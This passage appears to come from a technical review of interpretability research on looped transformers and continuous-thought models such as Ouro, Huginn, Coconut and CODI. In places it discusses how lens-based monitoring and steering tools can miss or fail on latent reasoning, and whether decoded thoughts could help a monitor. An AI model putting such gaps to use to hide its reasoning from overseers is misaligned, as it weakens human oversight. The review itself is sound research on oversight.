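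The ranking test is less convincing, partly because it involves only two steps. Each of Huginn's iterations has four layers, so the model could compute both results within one iteration. A reading taken once per iteration would then show both results rising together.

The readouts also gave different results. After the last of the four core layers, the logit lens produced words such as "unity" and "friendships", while the coda lens decoded the same state into digits. After the first core layer, the logit lens produced digits and the coda lens produced words such as "answer" and "clarification". A researcher who used only one of these tools, at the wrong layer, would conclude that Huginn wasn't doing arithmetic.

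Sesodia and colleagues suggest two more reasons why Huginn shows no clear sequence. In their own models, probes could read the nodes in most training runs, but the logit lens followed the walk in only one run for each number of iterations. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* used no probes, so it may have missed a sequence that they would have found. Huginn's number of iterations also varied during training, so it had no fixed number over which to spread its steps.

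### A chain with no visible links

The absence of intermediate entities from a vocabulary readout is weak evidence that a model skips reasoning steps. In *The Ignition Is Real, and It Lives at the Readout*, Lam-Muir (2026) trained a replica of Kohli and colleagues' model on the version of the data without merging paths, so the model should have to use every relation in the chain. It answered nearly all of 340 new questions of one to ten hops, yet the intermediate entities never appeared in the vocabulary readout at any iteration or chain length.

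The answer itself appeared suddenly. In a single iteration, its lead over the next-best token typically grew by about six or seven logits (the raw scores that the model turns into probabilities), after changing little in the iterations before. The iteration at which this happened rose with the number of hops:

| Hops | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
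| Answer first appears (median iteration) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Expected with doubling | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Expected with two hops, then three per iteration | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

A steady pace, with two hops in the first iteration and three in each later one, is a better guess than doubling. Both correctly predict that eight hops take three iterations, but the steady pace fits all ten medians, while doubling misses one. Longer chains would separate the two clearly, since eight iterations would reach 23 hops at the steady pace and many more with doubling. Kohli and colleagues' model with a random number of iterations, which never had more than eight in training, got above 90% on chains of up to 22 hops, about as far as the steady pace predicts.

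The model may pass through the intermediate entities but store them in a form that the vocabulary readout can't decode. Or it may combine the relations first and then apply the result to the starting entity, which would leave no intermediate entities to find. Lam-Muir didn't test these explanations by altering the hidden states. The study has a single author, who relied on AI agents to build and run much of it, and it only compares training runs that share a random seed. Even so, it shows that a model can solve multi-hop questions without its intermediate results showing up in this kind of readout. Failing to find them in Huginn is therefore weak evidence that they aren't there.

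### What a readout leaves out

A readout can miss something for a simple mathematical reason. Before turning a hidden state into a prediction, most models rescale it to a standard size. For a hidden state *h*, therefore,

$$\text{readout}(\alpha h) = \text{readout}(h) \quad \text{for every } \alpha > 0$$

and the size of *h* has no effect on the output. The loop can still carry that size forward, because each layer adds to the state it receives. Sharma and Vu (2026), in *Dense Supervision Is Not Enough*, trained looped models of 44 and 129 million parameters and scored their predictions after each of four iterations. The size of the final state grew to about 39,000 in the smaller model and 56,000 in the larger one. When the researchers removed the rescaling from the readout, so that training could act on the size, it stayed below 100.

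This growth matters because an iteration barely changes the direction of a very large state, and the readout uses only the direction. When the models with very large states stopped after one iteration, their perplexity rose by less than 1%. Versions with smaller states did improve with more iterations, so someone who tested only the models with very large states might wrongly conclude that looping doesn't help.

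Sharma and Vu show that a loop can carry information that a readout can't reveal, but the hidden quantity in these models, the size of the state, wasn't a reasoning step. When they reset the states to their size after the first iteration, the predictions hardly changed. Lam-Muir saw a similar effect in the replica, where nearly all the movement changed only the size of the state once the answer had appeared.

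A model's state may also keep moving after its answer has settled. Park and Rusch found this in the Sudoku model FPRM, whose state keeps oscillating. They built a model whose stopping rule ignores certain rotations of the state. It stopped after a median of 27 steps, compared with 122 for FPRM, and 0.1% of its finished answers were wrong, compared with 8.9%. The two models may solve puzzles differently, so the 95-step gap doesn't measure wasted work in FPRM. But it would clearly be a mistake to count every iteration until the state stops moving as a reasoning step.

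The number of iterations that a trained exit gate chooses is no better as a count of reasoning steps. In Ouro and similar models, the gate also weights the training loss at each iteration, so it shapes the states it later chooses between. Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026), in *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, separated these two roles on arithmetic problems with up to ten operations. They trained a model without a gate, using fixed loss weights for its six iterations. Simple rules, such as stopping when the model is confident enough, often matched or beat learned gates. When gates did poorly, the main cause was how training with a gate had shaped the states.

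Training every iteration to predict the final answer, as Ouro's developers did, may also hide intermediate results. This training rewards each iteration for having a draft answer ready for the readout, so the model has to keep any intermediate result it computes somewhere else.

Tests that remove iterations are also uninformative once a model has settled at a fixed point, where skipping an iteration makes no difference by definition. Zhang and colleagues trained 64 looped models on two simple tasks and tried skipping one iteration. In the 50 models with enough correct answers to test, every correct answer stayed correct. These models had finished early and settled at a fixed point, so the result doesn't show whether they had worked in steps. Finding that out would require examining the iterations before the fixed point.

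### Replacing one step with another

Three of these studies also altered hidden states to check whether the model uses its intermediate results. Kohli and colleagues corrupted the first hop of two-hop questions, then restored the original hidden state in one place at a time. In the looped model, restoring it at any layer of the first iteration helped recover the right answer, as expected if the first iteration performs the first hop.

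Zhang and colleagues replaced the state at one position in the list of shuffles. Answers at later positions that the model had already solved were unaffected, while answers at those it had not yet solved became incorrect. The boundary between the two groups moved along the list at the pace the researchers had measured. This is good evidence that the model uses the walk to compute its answers, and that the walk is not just a pattern in the readout.

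Sesodia and colleagues came closest to swapping one intermediate node for another. They took two prompts with the same ring but different starting nodes, copied the hidden state at the answer position from one run into the other, and let the remaining iterations run as usual. In two of three trained models, copying the state after the second iteration or later always produced the answer to the prompt the state came from. In the third, this was true only from the sixth iteration on.

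The copied state determines the answer, but it might contain the starting node or the finished answer rather than a current node from which the next iteration makes another hop. A second test distinguishes these possibilities by using two prompts that start at the same node but have different rings. If the question asks for six hops and the researchers copy the state from the first prompt to the second after three, a model that hops from its current node should make the last three hops on the second prompt's ring. It should then end at a node that is usually the answer to neither prompt. Only one of five models gave this mixed answer more often than chance, and it did so at most 19% of the time.

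So even when probes can read the nodes in order, the state usually doesn't work as a simple pointer to the current node. It may also contain information about the ring it came from, or the model may store part of the walk at other positions in the prompt. The strictest test of similarity is how a model responds when someone alters an intermediate result, and by that test these small loops don't yet behave like a model that simply follows arrows.

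A version of this test on a pretrained looped language model would settle the question. Researchers would ask the model for eight hops and check its state after each layer, since one iteration may contain several hops. When they found node 3 in the state, they would replace it with another node from the ring and leave everything else unchanged. If the model moves one hop at a time, its answer should become the node five hops after the replacement, or two hops after it if they replace node 6 instead. A model that doubles the number of hops at each step would have only nodes 2 and 4 to replace, and a model that uses a shortcut would give the same answer regardless of the replacement.

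The model must be able to answer such questions without writing out intermediate steps. Huginn is a poor candidate because it scored 19% on two-operation sums. Extra training on the task could fix this, but it could also create the steps the researchers are looking for. The test would be most informative on a looped language model that can already follow long chains, but none of these studies ran it on one.

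## Do looped and ordinary transformers organise their computation alike?

Unlike the arrow-following models, language models that handle ordinary text have no known steps to look for, so most studies of them make a coarser comparison, of the kind of work each layer does. In an ordinary transformer, this work changes from the first layer to the last. A looped transformer could spread the same changes over all its iterations, as a deeper ordinary transformer would over its layers, or repeat them all in every iteration.

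### From reading the text to predicting the next token

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers from ordinary models of 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and also swapped neighbouring ones. Without retraining, the models kept 72–95% of their prediction accuracy. Changing the first layer was disastrous, but the middle layers tolerated both changes well, and swapping two of them did less harm than deleting one. Neighbouring middle layers apparently do work whose order matters little. From these and other experiments, Lad and colleagues propose four stages:

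| Stage | What the layers do | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenisation | Join nearby tokens into words and names | Attention goes mostly to the last few tokens, and deleting a layer is ruinous |
| Feature engineering | Build up information about the text | Probes improve, but the logit lens shows little progress towards a prediction |
| Prediction ensembling | Turn this information into candidates for the next token | From about halfway, the logit lens approaches the final output |
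| Residual sharpening | Remove unsuitable candidates | Neurons that suppress tokens outnumber those that promote them |

The boundaries are fuzzy, and the stages describe averages over many tokens. Recalling a fact, for example, may take a course of its own.

Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, instead divide the stack into three phases, based on models of 410 million to 120 billion parameters. Roughly the first 20% of the layers mix information widely between positions. Mixing then largely stops until about 85% of the depth, and the last layers refine the prediction. The middle phase begins when the first token's vector suddenly grows at least a thousandfold. Many attention heads then put most of their weight on this token, which contributes almost nothing, so these heads have little effect. When the researchers prevented this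 growth in Llama 3 8B, the heads no longer concentrated their weight on the first token.

### A path that repeats

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) looked for these stages in four looped models: Huginn, Ouro 1.4B, retrofitted Llama and Parcae. Retrofitted Llama began as an ordinary Llama model with a billion parameters, which other researchers converted into a looped model through further training. Parcae is a family of looped models with up to 770 million parameters.

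They began with fixed points. A whole iteration leaves such a state unchanged, but the layers inside the block can still change it. Take a block of two layers and a state that is a single number. Layer 1 halves the number and adds 3, and layer 2 halves the result. Starting from 10, the state goes as follows:

| Iteration | After layer 1 | After layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 2.5 |
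| 3 | 4.25 | 2.13 |
| 4 | 4.06 | 2.03 |

Someone who looks only at the end of each iteration sees the state settle at 2. Inside the block, it keeps going from 2 to 4 and back, so each layer has a fixed point of its own. This holds for any loop. If *B*₁ and *B*₂ are the layers and *x* is a fixed point of the block, then

$$B_2(B_1(x)) = x \quad \Rightarrow \quad B_1(B_2(y)) = y, \quad \text{where } y = B_1(x)$$

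and the same argument works for longer blocks.

Blayney and colleagues ran the models for 128 iterations and measured how far each layer's output was from its final value. In Huginn, retrofitted Llama and Parcae, every layer's output quickly settled, so the state followed nearly the same path through the layers in each iteration. By a rough classification, about 0.02% of tokens in Huginn circled or drifted instead. Ouro kept drifting without reaching a fixed point. Once a model has settled, its layers still change the state, but they make the same changes in every iteration.

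### The stages recur in every iteration

To find the stages, Blayney and colleagues measured how widely each layer spreads its attention. For the token at position *i*, they take the entropy of its attention weights and divide it by the highest possible value:

$$\text{mixing score} = \text{average over positions of } \frac{H(\text{attention weights at position } i)}{\log i}$$

A token at position 8 scores 1 if it attends equally to all eight positions up to its own, 1/3 if it splits its attention evenly between two of them, and 0 if it attends to only one. The researchers plotted these scores against depth to get a profile for each model, which they compared with that of an ordinary model. A looped model's profile covers the prelude, one iteration of the core and the coda.

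| Looped model | Layers in prelude, core and coda | Ordinary model in the comparison | Reaches a fixed point | Correlation of profiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrofitted Llama | 4, 6, 4 | Llama 3.2 1B | Yes | 0.89 |
| Parcae 770M | 6, 6, 6 | The same design, trained with one iteration | Yes | 0.81 |
| Ouro 1.4B | 0, 24, 0 | Llama 3.2 1B | No | 0.47 |
| Huginn | 2, 4, 2 | Llama 3.2 1B | Yes | −0.24 |

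In all the looped models but Huginn, each iteration goes through roughly the same sequence as the matching part of an ordinary model. Other measurements also show this repetition in Ouro. Its late layers bring the state close to a next-token prediction, the early layers of the next iteration undo this, and the late layers restore it. Ouro 2.6B, made by duplicating the smaller model's layers, goes through the sequence twice per iteration, or eight times per token.

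The two highest correlations make looped and ordinary transformers look more alike than they are. Retrofitted Llama started with layers from the model it is compared with, and in both its profile and Parcae's, more than half of the layers are in the prelude and coda, which run only once. Ouro is the better test because all its layers are in the loop and it was trained from scratch, and its correlation is only moderate.

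The pattern could also have arisen because Ouro's training rewarded a good prediction after every iteration. Blayney and colleagues therefore trained small models that always ran four iterations and received a training signal only after the last. These models also developed stages that recur in every iteration. But when the core received the processed input again at each iteration, as Huginn's does, only the final iteration closely resembled an ordinary model.

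Huginn, perhaps the best-studied looped language model, doesn't fit the pattern. Its stages are the least like an ordinary model's, probably because it rescales the residual stream after every attention and feed-forward step. This prevents any vector from growing to the extreme size that starts the middle phase in ordinary models. When the researchers suppressed such growth in retrofitted Llama, its stages also stopped resembling those of the ordinary model.

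### Are the iterations extra layers?

Ouro 1.4B runs 24 layers four times, for a total of 96. Layer 48 is the last layer of the second iteration, where the state is ready for the output step. In an ordinary 96-layer model, layer 48 would be in the middle phase, far from a prediction. Extra iterations therefore add computation as extra layers do, but they don't spread one sequence of stages over more layers. Each iteration is more like a complete pass through a shallower model, starting from the previous pass's result. A researcher who matched the two models by layer number would be comparing different stages at layer 48.

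The design causes some of this repetition. A layer has the same weights in every iteration, and near a fixed point it also receives nearly the same input, so it computes nearly the same output. The stages within an iteration also occur in an order similar to that of an ordinary model, which is more informative because looping does not require it.

Whether the stages persist when a model runs for more iterations than in training depends on its state converging to a fixed point. Blayney and colleagues trained versions of a 140-million-parameter Parcae model, with at most 16 iterations, that carried different fractions of the state directly into the next iteration. With a fraction of 0.25, the stages and the quality of the predictions stayed stable up to 128 iterations. With a fraction of 1, the state kept growing, the stages drifted and predictions got worse. Ouro's stages drift in the same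 way, which may partly explain why its accuracy falls when it runs for too long.

None of these experiments tests whether two models compute the same intermediate results or use them in the same way. Two models can spread their attention similarly at every depth and still retrieve different facts. The experiments show a coarser similarity, which the accuracy of the models' answers wouldn't reveal but which doesn't identify any step of reasoning. The ordinary models in the comparison also have only about a billion parameters. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found their phases in models of up to 120 billion parameters, so researchers could compare the profile of a small looped model with that of a much larger ordinary one, but Blayney and colleagues did not.

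### How much the late layers matter

An ordinary model may have many layers and still do most of its work in the earlier ones. Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2026), in *From Growing to Looping*, checked whether looping changes this. They compared four models that all run 24 layers and have the same width as an ordinary 1.7-billion-parameter model:

- the ordinary model itself, with 24 different layers;
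- a fully looped model, which runs four layers six times;
- a middle-looped model, with four layers before the loop, four layers that run four times and four layers after it;
- a grown model, which began training with few layers and gained more by copying those in the middle, after which the copies could develop separately.

They used three measures of how much the late layers matter. The depth score is the average position of a layer, weighted by the effect *e* that an intervention at each layer has on the output:

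$$\text{depth score} = \frac{\sum_{\ell} \ell \, e_\ell}{\sum_{\ell} e_\ell}$$

For a model with four layers and effects of 4, 2, 1 and 1, the score is 15/8, or about 1.9. If all four layers had the same effect, it would be 2.5. The other two measures use the tuned lens, a logit lens with a small trained adapter for each layer. The first counts how many of the top five next-token candidates at a layer are also in the final output's top five. The second is how accurate the model would be if it stopped at that layer.

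By all three measures, the looped and grown models relied on their late layers more than the ordinary model did. On a task that required tracking the values of variables, the ordinary model's accuracy levelled off earlier, while the other models kept improving. In the looped and grown models, the contribution of attention rose and fell in a four-layer cycle, which matches the size of the repeated or copied block.

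However, relying more on late layers doesn't make a model better at reasoning in general:

| | Ordinary | Fully looped | Middle-looped | Grown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different layers | 24 | 4 | 12 | 24 |
| Reasoning primitives | 34.6 | 33.8 | 39.9 | 48.0 |
| Maths word problems | 13.6 | 3.4 | 6.9 | 18.2 |
| Questions answered from memory | 18.6 | 15.1 | 17.0 | 19.1 |

On maths word problems, the looped models scored at most about half as high as the ordinary one, a far larger gap than Saunshi and colleagues found between similar designs. Ordinary models also do not always finish early. Sesodia and colleagues saw one trained only on following arrows do nearly all its hops in its last few layers.

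The grown model has no shared weights, yet it behaves like a looped one in another respect. Repeating four of its middle layers at inference raised its accuracy on one copying task by up to a factor of two, although it had never trained with repetition. The ordinary model rarely gained from this. A model without shared weights can therefore acquire a loop-like organisation from its training, and the training details of frontier models are generally not public.

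### Why swapping layers harms a full loop more

Kapl and colleagues then swapped layers in the middle of each model. The ordinary, grown and middle-looped models lost fairly little accuracy, as Lad and colleagues' results would suggest. The fully looped model lost much more, in predicting the last word of a passage and in tracking variables.

The recurring stages are a plausible explanation, though nobody has tested it directly. A fully looped model with four layers has to fit every stage from reading to predicting into those four, so two neighbouring layers probably do quite different jobs. Swapping them could make the model use information before it has gathered it. In an ordinary 24-layer model, two neighbouring layers in the middle usually belong to the same stage. The middle-looped model also repeats only four layers, but separate layers handle the beginning and end, so the loop covers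 only the middle stages. Kapl and colleagues likewise attribute the model's robustness to these separate layers.

Swapping layers tests how the models respond to interference, which is the idea behind the strictest kind of similarity, but it disturbs everything a layer does rather than a single intermediate result. All the models had the same depth and at most 1.7 billion parameters, so this comparison also lacks a large ordinary model. Lad and colleagues found that models with more layers tolerate such changes better, so a fully looped model would probably differ even more from a large ordinary model than from the one tested here.

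### The Jacobian lens

The logit lens can misread the middle layers, because they may represent a word differently from the last layer. Before applying the output step, the Jacobian lens translates the hidden state into the form that a later layer uses. It does so with a matrix,

$$J_v = \text{average of } \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_v}$$

which records how a small change to the state *h<sub>v</sub>* at layer *v* affects the state *h<sub>t</sub>* at a later target layer *t*, averaged over many texts.

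Suppose a state has two numbers, which the output step treats as the scores for "boot" and "Italy". At layer 20 the state is (3, 1), so the logit lens gives "boot". If the remaining layers swap the two numbers, the Jacobian lens includes this swap, turns (3, 1) into (1, 3) and gives "Italy". Used in reverse, the Jacobian lens gives the direction in which to push the state at layer 20 to add, remove or replace a concept.

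Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues used this tool in *Verbalizable representations form a global workspace in language models*, published in July 2026. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) describes the earlier paper's finding that an ordinary transformer has a band of middle layers whose contents the model can put into words. Changing these contents changes the model's behaviour, and the model uses them more for flexible tasks than for automatic ones. The name "global workspace" comes from a theory of the mind in which a small store of information is available to many processes at once. In the brain, such a store is thought to depend on looping signals, which an ordinary transformer lacks within a forward pass.

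Wang and Reid applied the lens to Ouro 2.6B, to Huginn with 16 iterations and, for comparison, to Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary model with 64 layers. Both looped models had contents that were readable with the lens and affected their answers, but these contents were not in one band at a fixed depth.

In Ouro, the contents form anew in each iteration. Given the riddle "The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is", the middle layers of the first iteration contain words such as "footwear". "Italy", which isn't in the prompt, appears in the second iteration and remains in the later ones. When the prompt asks for the capital of the country with the Eiffel Tower, "Paris" is present after the first iteration, but the answer to 47 + 38 settles only in the fourth. The riddle shows an intermediate result appearing in a looped language model. This is evidence for the second kind of similarity,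 but a few examples can't establish how common such results are.

In Huginn, a lens works only if its target is no more than about two iterations ahead. Wang and Reid used a separate lens for each part of the loop and gave Huginn a prompt asking for the capital of the country famous for sushi. They could read "Tokyo" by the second or third iteration, and it remained readable through all 16. Because Tokyo is the answer, this doesn't show that Huginn found Japan first. On a version of the boot riddle, Italy hardly appeared at any depth, and Huginn wrongly gave the euro as the currency before 2002.

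For questions like these, Huginn's later iterations seem to recompute the answer from the input rather than simply store "Tokyo" from one iteration to the next or build on a long chain of earlier results. Wang and Reid replaced the core's input with the input from a prompt that differed by one word. The model gave the new prompt's answer in all 30 trials, even when they replaced the input after 12 of the 16 iterations.

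The matrices also help show whether iterations act as extra layers. When the target was Ouro's final output, a layer's matrices from two different iterations were no more similar than those of any two layers (0.68 against 0.71 on average, where 1 means identical up to scale). When the target was the end of the layer's own iteration, the similarity was 0.89, and in Huginn it was above 0.99. A layer's effect on the final output therefore depends on when it runs, as in an ordinary stack, but its effect on the end of its own iteration is much the same each time.

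### Changing a concept in the middle of a loop

Wang and Reid also ran the kind of experiment the strictest test requires. On questions whose answer depends on an intermediate concept, they replaced that concept with another and checked whether the model gave the answer that follows from the replacement. The other two rows of the table cover what a model can report. In one test, they replaced a word the model was about to say and counted how often the new word entered its top five candidates. In the other, they inserted an unrelated concept and checked whether the model could name it.

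| | Qwen3.6-27B | Ouro 2.6B | Huginn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer follows the replaced concept | 42% | 38% | 13% |
| Model reports the replaced word | 69% | 80% | 98% |
| Model names an inserted concept | 0% | 31% | 0% |

Ouro comes close to the ordinary model in the first row, despite having a tenth of its parameters. Huginn's low score is harder to interpret because the model answered only 44% of these questions correctly before any change.

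But in Ouro, the researchers had to repeat the replacement in the second, third and fourth iterations to get the same result, with the new answer winning in 38% of cases. Making the replacement in the second iteration alone worked in 21%. When it failed, the new answer rose to about seventh place by the end of that iteration, then fell back as the later iterations recovered the original. The later iterations could not always recover the original answer. Removing a single concept in the second iteration changed none of 42 correct answers, but removing the ten directions that best described the state left only six correct.

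This matters for monitoring and steering tools developed on one kind of model and used on the other. An edit that works when applied once in an ordinary model may have to be repeated in every remaining iteration of a looped model like Ouro, and a lens aimed at the final output would miss most of what the earlier iterations contain. Wang and Reid attribute both problems to the boundary between iterations, where Ouro's training forces the state into a form close to a next-token prediction. Their lens couldn't translate "Italy" across this boundary, though "Italy" was present on both sides. A linear translation can fail even when the information is preserved, but the repaired answers also suggest that the next iteration recomputes it.

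Viakhirev, Borodin and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Rather Than Normalisation Keeps Depth Reusable in Looped Language Models*, found another way this boundary matters. Ouro rescales its state between iterations. When they removed this step, the model's accuracy on true-or-false questions about logic circuits fell from 64% to zero at four iterations, far below the 50% expected from guessing, because it no longer answered "true" or "false". Yet small models trained without the step from the start did at least as well as those trained with it, and better when they ran for longer than in training. A model that has learned to loop with the step therefore depends on it, even though looping doesn't require it. Results about the boundary in Ouro may not apply to loops trained differently.

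Of these studies, Wang and Reid's comes closest to comparing a small looped model with a large ordinary one, and it is the only one to look for specific intermediate results and alter them. But it can't separate the effect of looping from the effects of other differences between the three models, including size and training data. Isolating looping would require an ordinary model with Ouro's size and training, and testing whether the similarity holds at the frontier would require an ordinary model much larger than Qwen3.6-27B. The lens also can't detect information that has no effect on the next token, such as a plan the model isn't yet acting on, so two models could match on all these tests and still differ in the information they hold but aren't yet using.

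## Do continuous thoughts carry the reasoning?

Unlike loop iterations, continuous thoughts replace written reasoning. Most models trained to use them learn from written solutions whose steps are removed during training, so researchers know which steps the thoughts replaced. They can check whether the thoughts contain those steps, and whether the answer depends on them.

### How Coconut replaces written steps

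Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, named their method Coconut, for "chain of continuous thought". A special token after the question starts the latent reasoning, and from then on the last layer's hidden state *h*<sub>k</sub> serves as the next input:

$$\text{written reasoning: } x_{k+1} = \text{embedding}(\text{token chosen from } h_k)$$
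$$\text{continuous thought: } x_{k+1} = h_k$$

After a set number of thoughts, often six, another special token ends the latent reasoning and the model writes its answer.

An ordinary model has never received its own final hidden states as input, and nobody can say in advance which vector would make a good thought. Coconut therefore starts with a model that writes out its steps and replaces them one at a time, beginning with the earliest. Take a GSM8K problem that asks how long someone spends on three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each. With one thought per step, the training text changes like this:

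| Stage | Between the question and the answer, 70 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 × 3 = 30; 5 × 8 = 40; 30 + 40 = 70 |
| 1 | thought; 5 × 8 = 40; 30 + 40 = 70 |
| 2 | thought; thought; 30 + 40 = 70 |
| 3 | thought; thought; thought |

The loss at stage *k* depends only on how well the model predicts the text that remains:

$$-\log p(\text{steps } k+1 \text{ onwards, and the answer} \mid \text{question, thoughts } 1 \text{ to } k)$$

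Nothing in this loss requires the first thought to represent 30. It can hold anything that helps the model predict what comes later.

Besides GSM8K, Hao and colleagues used two sets of logic puzzles, ProntoQA and ProsQA. These list rules such as "every zib is a lop" and ask which category something belongs to. ProntoQA takes six steps, while ProsQA takes three to six but has more paths that lead nowhere. Their base model was GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters:

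| Method | GSM8K | ProntoQA | ProsQA | Tokens used on ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 16.5% | 93.8% | 76.7% | 8.2 |
| Written reasoning | 42.9% | 98.8% | 77.5% | 49.4 |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 99.8% | 97.0% | 14.2 |
| Coconut without the gradual replacement | 14.4% | 52.4% | 76.1% | 14.2 |

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, later reproduced the Coconut scores to within a percentage point.

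Coconut does worse than written reasoning on maths but far better on ProsQA. Hao and colleagues attribute this to how much a thought can hold. If every zib is both a lop and a mur, a written step has to pursue one of the two, while a vector can represent both and the next thought can represent everything that follows from either. The model would then be performing a breadth-first search, which explores all paths one step at a time. Later theoretical work supports the idea in principle. The number of thoughts needed to decide whether a path connects two points in a network grows linearly, while the number of written steps grows quadratically.

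### How CODI trains thoughts against written reasoning

Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, give the thoughts a more direct target. One model learns two tasks side by side. As the teacher, it writes out its steps and then answers. As the student, it answers the same question after a few continuous thoughts. The training loss has three parts:

$$L = \alpha L_{\text{teacher}} + \beta L_{\text{student}} + \gamma L_{\text{KD}}$$

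The first two losses measure how well the model does each task. The third penalises differences between the teacher's and student's hidden states at one token just before the answer. By that token the teacher has processed its written solution, so its hidden state should reflect the result, and the student has to reach a similar state without the text. CODI also passes each thought through a small trained network before feeding it back.

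CODI works better than Coconut on maths. With GPT-2, it scores 43.7% on GSM8K, about the same as written reasoning. But it constrains the hidden state only at that one token, so the earlier thoughts could still reach the right state without following the written steps.

### Do the models need their thoughts?

Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, tested whether continuous thoughts carry the reasoning by ending the latent reasoning early. They trained Coconut and CODI versions of GPT-2 and a one-billion-parameter Llama model, all with six thoughts, and forced them to answer after zero to five. On ProntoQA and ProsQA, the models almost always gave the same answer with no thoughts as with all six. Models with written reasoning needed 47% to 98% of their steps before their answers stopped changing.

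If Coconut can solve ProsQA without any thoughts, a search carried out in the thoughts can't be what gives it the advantage. Dilgren and Wiegreffe suspected the training, because the models that answered immediately had never seen the written solutions. They therefore trained models that could answer in all three ways, immediately, after thoughts or after written steps, and compared the three within each model. A positive number below means that the thoughts did better, in percentage points:

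| Model | Maths, against immediate answers | Maths, against written reasoning | ProsQA, against immediate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut, GPT-2 | −0.3 | −19.2 | 0.0 |
| Coconut, Llama 1B | +0.9 | −29.3 | 0.0 |
| CODI, GPT-2 | +5.9 | −3.5 | +0.2 |
| CODI, Llama 1B | −2.4 | −19.9 | −0.4 |

The gain on ProsQA disappears. The model benefited from training on the written solutions, but the continuous thoughts added nothing when it answered. The model might still search while it processes the question, but it would do so within ordinary forward passes.

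The thoughts helped almost as little on maths, where only CODI with GPT-2 gained more than a point from them. Yet on maths, unlike on the logic puzzles, ending the thoughts early did change the answers of the models trained only to use thoughts. Both results can hold because a model that has always had six thoughts may come to rely on them without solving more problems than a model trained to answer at once. Measuring what the thoughts add therefore requires the comparison within one model, since ending them early only shows whether a model depends on them.

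### Reading the steps in the thoughts

Since the models do use their thoughts on maths problems, Dilgren and Wiegreffe looked in those thoughts for the steps of the written solution. They converted each thought into vocabulary tokens, as in the logit lens, and took the ten most likely. For the puzzle problem, Coconut with GPT-2 gave 3 and 10 near the top, then 30, then 5 and 8, then 40, and finally 70, which is the written solution without its operators.

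To measure how often this happens, they searched for whole solutions in which the numbers used in each step appear before its result. They found the reference solution in 54% of the problems that Coconut with GPT-2 got right. The share rose to 65% when they accepted other valid solutions, and to 93% when numbers could also come from the question. For the other three models, the share was only 65% to 71% with numbers from the question and 8% to 17% without them, so their thoughts mostly contain results. Solutions from other problems turned up only 2% to 8% of the time, so the top ten tokens don't contain enough numbers to match just any solution.

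They also tested the decoded steps by changing the question. If a thought that decodes to 40 represents 5 × 8, then changing eight sudokus to nine in the question should make it decode to 45. They made three such changes for each step. Among the problems that Coconut with GPT-2 got right, 67% had a complete decoded solution that passed every check, and 93% had one that passed at least one check per step. Such solutions were up to 62 percentage points less common among the problems it got wrong. This difference could help a monitor judge which answers to trust.

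These changes were all to the question, which affects everything the model computes. They therefore show that a thought tracks the right quantity, but not that the answer comes from it. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) argues that any claim about how such models work needs controls and causal tests. An earlier case study found that CODI's thoughts alternate between storing results and computing new ones. But *The Weight of Silence* (Kshirsagar, 2026) describes a later analysis that found the same alternation in control models without CODI's recurrence or training method.

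### Swapping and removing thoughts

Zhang, Tang and colleagues altered the continuous thoughts in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, each using five thoughts. In one experiment, they swapped thoughts between different MMLU exam questions, and accuracy barely changed. Llama 3 8B scored 60.9% with the original thoughts and 61.0% with those from another question. When they swapped written reasoning instead, its accuracy fell from 62.8% to 43.4%.

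They also tried to push the models' hidden states from "harmful request" towards "safe request" and counted how often the response changed as intended. For Llama 3 8B, this worked in 50% of cases when they altered the written steps and in 5% when they altered the continuous thoughts. They conclude that the thoughts are placeholders and that the base model does the reasoning without them.

That conclusion is too general for the evidence. The models learned to use thoughts on ProntoQA, where Dilgren and Wiegreffe's models hardly needed any, but were tested on exam questions and harmful requests. Thoughts that were never needed for a calculation would be easy to replace. Written reasoning from another question is also a severe disturbance, since it may state a wrong answer outright. Swapping the thoughts still changed 8% to 23% of answers, even where accuracy stayed about the same.

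A second set of experiments tested whether Coconut learns shortcuts. When about 75% of the correct answers in the training data were option C, the share of the model's wrong answers that were C rose from roughly 30% to 70%. For HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts, the researchers trained the model with added passages that hinted at the right answer. The trained model scored nearly 100% when such a passage supported the right answer, 13% when there was no such passage, and almost zero when the passage supported a wrong one. Coconut clearly learns these shortcuts, but the experiments compared only Coconut models, so a model trained on the same data with written steps might have learned them too.

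Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, tested Coconut and CODI on GPT-2, a one-billion-parameter Llama model and Qwen3-4B. The models had learned continuous thoughts for the task they were tested on. The researchers replaced one of the six thoughts with zeros and counted how many answers changed. On GSM8K, the share of changed answers reached 10% to 20% or more for several models, often peaking when one of the middle thoughts was replaced. On commonsense questions, it mostly stayed below 10%. Stronger base models were less sensitive to the replacement.

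They then traced how each thought affects the later ones. In written reasoning, a step mainly influenced the next step, but continuous thoughts often affected later thoughts without going through the next one. In Coconut, the early thoughts tended to affect the last one directly. If each thought took the previous result and added a step to it, the influence should have passed from each thought to the next.

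The same study has some evidence about whether thoughts keep several possibilities open. On yes-or-no questions where repeated runs gave both answers, the researchers read out the probability of each answer after every thought and took the smaller one:

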